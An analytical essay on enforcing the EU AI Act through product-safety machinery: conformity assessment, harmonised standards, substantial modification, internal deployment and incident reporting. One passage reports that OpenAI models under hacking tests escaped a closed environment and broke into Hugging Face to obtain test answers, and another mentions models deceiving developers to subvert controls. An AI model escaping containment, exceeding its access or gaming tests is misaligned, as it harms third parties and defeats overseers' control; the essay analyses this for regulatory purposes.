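# Can AI regulation be enforced like product-safety law? Compliance deadlines, conformity assessment and market surveillance

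## How product-safety law is enforced, and the case for treating AI the same way

Product-safety law sets out what dangers manufactured goods may not pose, who has to show that they are safe, and who checks. In the European Union it covers toys, lifts, machines, medical devices, radio equipment and much else. Under most of these rules, legislators set safety goals, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and public inspectors look for failures afterwards. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence whose central part works the same way. A program that ranks job applicants will soon have to go through much the same steps as a toy train. Whether they can work as well for the program has to be judged step by step, so it helps to see first how they work for the train.

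### From legal requirement to recall

Take a painted wooden train for three-year-olds. Its maker starts from the law, which for toys is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025). It covers anything designed or intended for play by children under 14, and it sets *essential requirements*, meaning broad safety goals with little technical detail. Some of these address a known kind of hazard, such as flammability, chemicals or small parts. A general requirement catches hazards that nobody has listed yet. The maker must reckon with foreseeable use as well as intended use, because children chew paint. For a few substances the legislators did go into numbers: they set the limits for lead and five other very toxic substances at half of what the relevant scientific body considers safe. (The new rules apply in full only from 1 August 2030, according to the Product Compliance Institute's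 *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025). Until then a 2009 directive with the same structure governs.)

The requirement that a toy train must not choke a child is too general for an engineer to work from. The engineer needs to know how small a part may be, and how hard to pull on a wheel to test whether it will stay on. European standards bodies set out these details in a *harmonised standard*, at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive). Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker who follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a *presumption of conformity*. This means that authorities must assume the train meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A maker who uses another method has to prove that it works.

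The next step is *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows before sale that the product meets the requirements. The maker analyses the hazards, runs the tests and puts the results in a technical file. If the maker has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant hazards, it may carry out the whole assessment itself. If not, it must take a specimen to a *notified body*, an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to examine such products.

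The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and puts the CE mark on the train. The mark usually records only the manufacturer's own claim, and no official has seen the product, though buyers often take the mark for an official seal of approval. The marked train can be sold in every member state without further permission. Lawyers call the first supply of the train in the EU *placing on the market*, and the train must satisfy the rules in force on that day.

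Public inspectors get involved only at this stage. A *market surveillance authority* may buy the train in a shop, ask for the technical file and send the paint to a laboratory. If the paint contains too much lead, the authority can order the maker to correct the fault, withdraw the train from shops or recall it from people's homes. An alert system called Safety Gate then notifies the other member states.

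This system works tolerably well. The preamble to the new toy law cites a Commission evaluation which found that the 2009 directive was generally effective in protecting children, but that many unsafe and non-compliant toys remain on sale. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that inspectors checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products in 2026 and found that 42% lacked required information, which includes the name and contact details of a responsible person in the EU. Missing details don't make a product dangerous, but inspectors need someone to contact when they find one that is. The share of marketplaces registered with the Safety Gate portal had risen to 91%, from 53% a year earlier.

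### Where the model came from

European legislators used to write the technical details into the law. Until 1986 this required the agreement of every member state, so laws passed slowly and aged badly. A 1979 Court of Justice ruling reduced how much legislators had to agree on. German authorities had refused to admit Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained too little alcohol. The Court held that a country may keep out goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only for a serious reason of public interest, so legislators had to agree only on rules that addressed those reasons.

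National ministers drew that conclusion in the Council's *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985). Legislation would set only essential requirements. Standards bodies would write voluntary technical specifications, and authorities would have to presume that products following them were safe. Member states generally could not control goods before sale, but they could make spot checks on the market.

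In a clause of the 1985 text that matters a good deal for AI, the ministers wanted the essential requirements worded precisely enough for authorities to enforce them, and for certifiers to judge a product against the law even where no standard existed yet. The New Approach was therefore meant to work even when a standard was late. It suits only products similar enough to share the same essential requirements, and hazards that a technical standard can capture.

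Requirements and standards were not enough, because authorities in one country had little reason to trust a test done in another. In 1989 and 1990 the Council added a menu of assessment procedures, from the manufacturer's own checks to full examination by an outside body. In 2008 the EU combined these elements in the *New Legislative Framework*, which set common definitions, duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and rules for notified bodies, the CE mark and inspection. Its main novelty was the weight it gave to inspection. A separate regulation on market surveillance, adopted in 2019, replaced the inspection rules and paid more attention to online sales and cooperation with customs. It covers some 70 EU laws. The framework itself is the model for 30, according to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the revision of the New Legislative Framework* (2025).

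As the title of that consultation suggests, the model is itself being revised. One reason the Commission gave was the inadequate practices of notified bodies. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a "European product act" that groups the reviews of the framework, the market surveillance regulation and the rules on standards. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee to pay for surveillance and centralise enforcement. The AI Act is therefore based on a model whose certifiers and inspectors the Commission now wants to strengthen.

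### Three designs for enforcement

Product regimes differ most in whom a firm has to satisfy before it may sell.

| Design | Who decides before sale | Typical goods | What the design depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an authority | A public authority, which must say yes | New medicines, new aircraft types | The authority's own expertise |
| Assessment by a notified body | An independent body, usually private, which issues a certificate | Lifts, higher-risk medical devices | The body's competence and independence |
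| Self-declaration followed by inspection | The manufacturer, which checks the product and signs | Toys made to harmonised standards, most household electrical goods | Inspectors who find failures after sale |

All three designs include inspection after sale, but they rely on it to different degrees. Under self-declaration, some bad products will reach buyers, and the system depends on getting them back. That is bearable for the trains with lead paint, because they are physical objects, most are still in the country where they were sold, and the harm builds up over months. It would be a poor plan for an airliner. Approval avoids that problem by moving the cost and delay to before the sale, but it requires a regulator with people who understand the product about as well as its maker does. Legislators choose a design for each product, roughly according to the danger, and often combine designs.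 The 1985 text already allowed them to limit or remove a manufacturer's choice among means of proof.

### What the AI Act borrows, and what it does not

The Act sorts AI systems, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal (European Commission, *AI Act* page). Only high-risk systems go through the full product-safety sequence. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, or because it performs a safety function in a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery. When the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that high-risk systems would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

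For those systems, the process is much like the one for the train. The *provider*, the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name, takes the manufacturer's role. The essential requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards bodies are drafting matching harmonised standards, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through one by one. The provider assesses the system, on its own for most of the listed uses, then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines, as *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains. This process has not yet operated under binding obligations. The July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed the high-risk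 obligations by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products, according to the legal explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The rest of the Act works differently. It bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. No certificate can make them lawful, so an authority can only find and stop them. The newest ban, which the Omnibus added with effect from December 2026, covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems built for that purpose and to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The rule on safeguards closely resembles a safety requirement, but without an assessment before sale. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, also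 involve no certifier or CE mark.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Siegmann and Anderljung noted at the time that the Commission's original proposal did not class these models as high-risk, and legislators added specific duties later. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's nearest category to frontier AI, must evaluate them and assess their risks. Only the Commission, not national authorities, enforces these duties. When a company builds a recruitment agent on another firm's model, one set of rules applies to the model and another to the system, and Nannini and colleagues point out that two different firms may be accountable.

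Suppose the train's maker also brings out a teddy bear with a chatbot inside. Toy law governs the stuffing, the seams and the battery, and leaves the hazards of the AI to the AI Act. The bear is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component and the toy requires third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, narrowed the first condition. An AI system now has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, not when it merely assists or adds convenience. A chatbot meant for play probably doesn't meet that condition. Most parents would worry about what the bear tells their child. That would then come under the AI Act's transparency duties and the maker's ordinary toy-safety assessment, which should consider mental health where appropriate, but not under the full high-risk sequence.

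The Omnibus also moved AI inside machines to a sectoral approach that works through machinery law, as described in the explainer *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. It made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the market surveillance authority for many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. If such a system needs third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. For this small group of systems, the AI Act has moved from the second row of the table towards the first.

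### What "enforced" means

Enforcement is best judged by whether authorities detect violations, whether the violations are then corrected, and whether the prospect of both deters other firms. People often count fines instead because that is easier, but a company can pay a fine and go on selling the same unsafe product. Authorities can also enforce the law by quietly getting a fault repaired, without imposing a fine.

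The 1985 text has most of this already. A member state that finds a dangerous product must restrict it or take it off the market, even if the product carries a valid certificate. It must then tell the Commission whether the product failed the requirements, the maker misapplied a standard, or the standard itself was defective. Inspections can therefore lead to corrections in standards as well as products. If the Commission finds the action justified, the other member states must keep the product out too. The state that found the product must also take measures "against the author of the attestation", whether manufacturer or certifier. These measures are what deter false attestations and make a signature credible.

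Deterrence is also the hardest of the three to observe, because a year without sanctions under the AI Act could mean either that firms complied or that no authority checked.

### The argument for treating AI the same way

There are good reasons to enforce AI rules the way product-safety law is enforced. AI changes too fast for legislators to write its technical rules, and the New Approach was designed so that they don't have to. AI is also built into products that the framework already covers, so a separate regime would leave the maker of such a product with two unrelated procedures. The state does not have to examine every system, and a provider that cannot show compliance faces a strong sanction, the loss of a market of 27 countries. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung cited the EU's high regulatory capacity as a reason to expect that its AI rules would not be difficult to enforce. That forecast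 now looks doubtful, since in 2026 the EU justified the Omnibus partly by the late arrival of standards and of the national bodies that were to supervise and assess.

Spelled out, the argument that AI law can be enforced like product-safety law needs seven premises.

1. **There is a bounded product with a moment of sale.** The train is the same object in the factory, in the shop and in the nursery. An AI system must have edges too, and a date on which somebody places it on the market.
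2. **Its requirements can be tested.** A laboratory can measure lead. Somebody must be able to establish, with similar confidence, that a system is accurate enough or that a human can really oversee it.
3. **The deadline is credible.** Firms invest in compliance if they believe that the duties will bind on the announced day.
4. **The assessor is competent and independent.** Whoever examines the system must understand it and be free to say no.
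5. **Authorities can find failures and remove them.** This takes in systems that run on a server abroad and leave nothing on a shelf to seize.
6. **Authorities have the means to do so.** Legal powers are of little use without staff, money and technical access.
7. **All this carries over to frontier models.** What holds for a program that ranks job applicants must also hold for the most capable general-purpose models.

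The first six premises depend on one another, so when one is weak, more depends on those next to it. If requirements are hard to test, a certificate means less and inspectors have more to find. Where providers assess their own products, nobody independent checks a product before it reaches the buyer, so the fourth premise largely fails and the fifth and sixth have to compensate. The premises can also hold better for some systems than for others. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars already see the first premise under strain from AI agents, which adapt, delegate and act across chains of tools. The same premise holds rather well for a fixed exam-scoring program.

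It would be unfair to hold AI law to a higher standard than product-safety law meets in practice. Unsafe toys stay on sale, for example, but few people conclude that toy law can't be enforced.

Someone could accept the first six premises for high-risk systems and still reject the seventh. Under the Act, no notified body assesses a frontier model, the model carries no CE mark, and national inspectors have no authority to enforce the duties that apply to it. The AI Office supervises its provider and is the only body responsible for catching what the provider's own evaluation misses.

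## What counts as the product and when it reaches the market

A program that ranks job applicants can be quite similar to the wooden train, a self-contained product with a date of sale. A vendor builds one version of the program, assesses it and sells it. But the vendor often builds it on another company's language model. Both companies keep changing their parts after the sale, and the customer can change the settings.

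### The terms of the Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and AI models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A *model* is the trained component that does the inferring. The Act does not define models in general, only the *general-purpose AI model*, which shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different systems.

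Engineers can't measure generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Actual generality overrides this threshold, so a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count even if its training took ten times as much computation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

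A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For the listed uses, this description largely determines whether the system is high-risk, and it also determines what the conformity assessment must cover. The provider therefore partly defines the boundary of its own AI system by how it describes the system's use.

The duties then depend on three events, which don't all apply to models.

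| Event | Meaning in the Act | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | The first supply in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Putting into service | Supply for first use, either directly to the organisation that will use the system (the *deployer*) or for the provider's own use in the EU | AI systems |
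| Substantial modification | A later change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | AI systems |

After a substantial modification, a high-risk system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. The provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves alone, according to a think-tank study, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which draws here on the Commission's handbook of product rules, the Blue Guide. If a customer or another firm makes the change, that firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. (Older systems, already on sale when the high-risk rules begin to bind, mostly stay outside them until their design changes significantly.)

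### When somebody changes a part

CERRE considers a retailer that buys a hiring tool the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider. Smaller changes are harder to judge. The department might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, slightly changing how it performs for different demographic groups. Or it might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own settings screen, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data.

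The vendor may also replace the underlying language model, which can leave the recruiter's screen unchanged while considerably changing the accuracy of the rankings. Under the definition, whether the vendor must reassess the product depends largely on whether its initial assessment planned for the swap. The vendor can probably go ahead if that assessment was broad, but may have to reassess if it was narrow. CERRE calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice for providers. The definition therefore rewards vague assessments unless someone outside the firm reads them and objects.

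Sometimes the model's developer forces the change, for example by retiring the version that the vendor uses. A toy maker faces a similar problem when a supplier changes its paint, but it can keep using its old tins while it tests the new paint. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. As CERRE points out, the Act largely leaves out how companies along the supply chain should tell one another about changes.

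An ordinary chatbot that its provider updates every few weeks usually isn't high-risk, so nobody has done a conformity assessment, and there is no assessed version to compare updates with. The provider of the general-purpose model inside it does have duties, however. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle and, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), never produces a new model. Another company can produce one, but only by modifying the model with more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

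This rule means the provider doesn't have to start again every three weeks, and it also stops a provider from escaping old duties by renaming an update. The provider has to keep its documentation current throughout. But the law no longer refers to a fixed version, so an authority that evaluates the model in March may hold something quite different from what people are using in May. The one-third threshold is also crude. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) mentions institutions whose small fine-tuning runs on openly available models materially affected capabilities while using far less than a third of the original computation. Under the Commission's test, such an institution would normally not become a provider.

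### When somebody changes the use

A company that licenses a general chat assistant may use it to build a tool that turns a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has put the assistant to a high-risk use, even though the assistant itself is unchanged. CERRE finds it unclear whether an employer also becomes a provider if it simply gives the assistant to all its staff, and people in the personnel department ask it to summarise CVs or compare candidates systematically. A low threshold for becoming a provider would impose conformity assessments on many ordinary employers, while a high one would leave some real sorting of applicants unassessed.

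The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would shift more of the burden to the seller. If a provider presents its system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk from the start. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider that advertises the system for recruitment. Taken literally, the draft would require the seller of a broadly marketed assistant either to carry out a conformity assessment or to clearly exclude high-risk uses in all its materials. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Still, this approach is easier to enforce than one that depends on the customer's behaviour, because an inspector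 can read an advertisement but can't easily see what a personnel officer types into a chat window, and often the provider can't either.

Agents make the product even harder to define. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on its field of use, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on how it works internally. A recruitment agent might read one company's applicant database, book interviews in another's calendar and send rejections through a third's email service. Those suppliers may have nothing to do with AI, and they can change their software whenever they like. Nannini and colleagues therefore say the provider's first task is to make a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

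Such an inventory can't cover an action that nobody foresaw. CERRE imagines an agent with broad access to a firm's systems that drifts into a high-risk activity during a larger task. The rule on changed purposes was written for cases where a person decides to change the purpose, which nobody has done here. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft extends the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions where these serve a high-risk purpose. That helps classify the agent but doesn't settle which firm is responsible for it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If they are right, the provider cannot lawfully sell such an agent once those requirements apply.

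### Changes planned in advance

When a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, the resulting changes do not count as a substantial modification under the Act if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The general definition of substantial modification has a similar effect for other systems, since it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment.

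In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the providers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves, so they also approve their own plans. A vendor of hiring software could therefore have a vague plan that no outsider reviews until an inspector asks for the file.

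Plans of this kind work well for routine retraining. They could even work for replacing a whole model if the vendor commits to a test. For example, the vendor might agree to install a new model only if accuracy, and the differences between demographic groups, stay within stated limits on a fixed set of past applications. The choice of model would then matter less, but a new general-purpose model may still behave differently in ways the vendor did not think to measure.

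CERRE's hospital example shows another limit. Four systems from different vendors work in sequence. The first estimates the risk of an operation, and its score influences a second, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates. A fourth uses the warnings to help allocate beds. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, within its plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, and the unchanged ward system may perform worse because its vendor tested it with the old scores. No vendor has made a substantial modification. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* describes a similar gap in the rules on reporting accidents, criticising the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system is at fault.

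Small updates can also add up to a substantial change, and CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks for this. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, because it fears that providers would stop improving their products. CERRE's project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping routine updates exempt. The worry is still reasonable, because a rule that punished every update would also delay repairs.

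### How much ordinary product law already handles

Product lawyers can fairly reply that none of this is new. A car contains parts and software from many suppliers, and one manufacturer is responsible for the whole car. The Blue Guide recognises that software can be a component or a product, and it treats an update as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. From January 2027, the EU's new machinery law will contain a binding definition of substantial modification. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, has a definition with the same structure as the AI Act's. The Commission's draft guidance on that law considers whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. EU guidance on medical devices includes a flowchart and examples of significant and insignificant software changes.

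A similar list for hiring tools would settle many of CERRE's cases, and the Commission is preparing guidelines on modifications. For a high-risk system with one accountable vendor and a stated use, the reply seems right to me, and the difficulties are in the drafting. It is less convincing for general assistants and agents, because the older rules all compare a changed product with an assessed one, and an assistant has no assessed version. For general-purpose models, legislators largely gave up on regulating a fixed product and instead gave the provider duties that last as long as the model exists, an approach closer to bank supervision than to product inspection.

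### Before the model reaches the market

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release some models. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Whether the Act covers such internal use is an open question. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it mostly does. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies that system "for own use in the Union", and in his view a model that employees work with is part of such a system. He would exempt only what a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

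There are two obvious difficulties with applying the Act to internal use. A laboratory that uses its model only in California is not using it in the Union, although Pistillo thinks the Act might still apply if people in the EU use the model's outputs. And one of the most consequential internal uses is AI research, for which a developer would likely claim the research exemption. The Act's preamble offers some support for covering internal use. It exempts models that serve purely internal processes, but CERRE points out that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by explicitly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

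An accident in July 2026 made this a practical matter. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model in a closed environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being told to.

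The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that this exemption makes it unclear whether the Act covered the break-in. The exemption fits the unreleased model much better than Sol, which had already been released as OpenAI's flagship product when it was tested in July.

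The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the real world, but it probably does not meet this definition, because it was an accident rather than a trial that anyone at OpenAI set out to run.

Product-safety law was never meant for accidents of this kind. When a fireworks factory explodes, the relevant law is the one on industrial sites, not the rules on which fireworks a shop may sell. The AI Act's duties for providers of models with systemic risk are somewhat like the law on industrial sites. Providers must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show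 compliance, specifies that this includes development before release. Pistillo notes that, under the Code, a provider may continue developing a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

The duties reach back before release, but they bind providers that place general-purpose models on the market. If a developer later sells a model, the AI Office can ask how the developer contained it during testing. The office has a much weaker basis for asking about a model that never goes on sale. Under the Commission's rule on model lifecycles, an unreleased model from the same pre-training run as one already on the market would seem to be legally the same model, so the duties would already apply to it. They might not apply to an unreleased model from a new run. Whether the duties apply would then depend on how the model was trained, although it ought to depend on how dangerous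 the model is.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, whose enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Constantin (2026) cites press reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office has since sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

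Removing the exemption would be a poor remedy, since every failed experiment would then need a compliance file. But it is already hard to tell where the exemption ends. Developers post unreleased models on public comparison sites, send a share of their users' requests to a new version, or give selected customers a private preview. CERRE can't say with confidence which of these practices still count as testing. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world trials, with a registered plan, official oversight and the informed consent of participants, but general-purpose models have no such route. The exemption can also fail to cover people whom legislators hardly had in mind. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code or models alongside a paper may incur duties under the Act.

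American state laws suggest that a different trigger would not be enough by itself. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents". Three of these categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets all those conditions, and they observe that an authority would often need the report to find out whether an incident qualifies. They propose that developers report whatever is likely to change the public's understanding of the risks, including events involving unreleased models, which tend to be more capable than those on sale and may run with fewer safeguards.

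## Turning legal requirements into technical standards

Testing a painted toy for lead is straightforward. To imitate a child's stomach, a laboratory shakes scraped-off paint for an hour in dilute hydrochloric acid at body temperature, lets it stand for another hour and measures how much lead has dissolved. The 2009 toy directive, as later amended, allows up to 23 milligrams of lead per kilogram of scraped-off paint, and a harmonised standard, EN 71-3, describes the test. Two laboratories testing the same toy should get nearly the same figure, which both the maker and the inspector can compare with the limit.

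The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, set no limits of this kind. Most of the requirements depend on a word that somebody has to interpret.

| Article | What the Act requires | What needs interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
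| 10, data | Train and test the system on suitable data, and examine the data for bias | The data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before sale and keep it up to date | Little, since an annex lists the contents |
| 12, logging | Record events automatically while the system runs | Which events matter for tracing a risk |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers instructions and let them make sense of the output | The system must be "sufficiently transparent" |
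| 14, human oversight | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | People must be able to oversee it "effectively" |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Perform consistently, and withstand errors and attacks | The level must be "appropriate" |

Some of these requirements are much easier to test than others. An inspector can check whether a system keeps logs, and security testers can try to break in. Accuracy can be measured once somebody has chosen a measure, a set of test cases and a pass mark, but the Act supplies none of them. It only requires the provider to state the accuracy level in the instructions. Human oversight is harder to test because there is no agreement on what to measure.

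In product law, standards usually supply the figures, but the New Approach was meant to work even without standards. An authority can enforce little if it has only the AI Act's word "appropriate" to go on, so the Act depends on its standards more than toy law does.

### How a harmonised standard is made

The European Commission starts the process with a formal request for standards. It sent the first one on AI in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and an amended version in 2025. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards and had 195 eligible participants in spring 2025. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. They explain the law and warn of problems,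 but do not draft or vote.

A finished draft goes to the Commission for comments and then to a public enquiry. The engineer Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies have twelve weeks to comment and vote. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national bodies, representing enough of the population. A second, formal vote normally follows. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the emergency measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 for the late AI standards. A draft that passes the enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and small groups can finish the drafting.

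The Commission then assesses the standard against a checklist. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the firm that makes it. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and a provider that follows it gets the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

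So far one AI standard has completed this process. EN 18286 describes a quality management system, which is the set of procedures a firm uses to design, test, document and monitor its products. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote in January 2026, because the countries in favour were too few and had too small a combined population. The committee set aside five days in London to go through the disputed comments. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that a revised text was approved in June, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard.

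EN 18286 addresses mainly Article 17, which obliges providers to have a quality management system and is not among the requirements in the table. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it announces that "This standard changes everything". A vendor of hiring software that fully follows the standard gains a presumption that its procedures are in order, but not that the software ranks applicants accurately.

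### Where the other standards stand

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the status of the standards in July. Project records in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, show some later changes. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article | Last recorded stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Harmonised standard since October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
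| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 | Danish Standards |
| Data quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September | Danish Standards |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 | Danish Standards |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | 13 | Draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | 14 | Public enquiry until 7 October 2026 | DIN |
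| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | 15 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 | Danish Standards |

In February, accuracy still shared a draft with robustness, while logging, transparency and human oversight shared another. The committee has since split them up, and the part on accuracy, perhaps the first thing a buyer would ask about, is among the furthest behind. (General-purpose models have a code of practice in place of standards for now.)

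The delays are long and were one of the reasons for the Omnibus. The cybersecurity draft was due for public enquiry in August 2025 but reached that stage in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows a gap of more than fifteen months for logging, probably the most straightforward requirement. Smith's *AI regulation, standards and reality* (2026) reports that an international standard on logging was further along, at the final-draft stage in June. That standard may eventually cover part of Article 12, if the Commission accepts it.

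The standards took so long partly because the committee began work while legislators were still negotiating the law. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. Existing international standards helped less than many firms had hoped. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines "risk" differently. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people who have never dealt with the organisation. A bank could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and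 still harm applicants by wrongly refusing them loans.

Standards also require consensus. A document about office procedures drew over a thousand comments, which suggests there will be much disagreement over the standards on bias and human oversight.

### The fallback, and the standards still to be ordered

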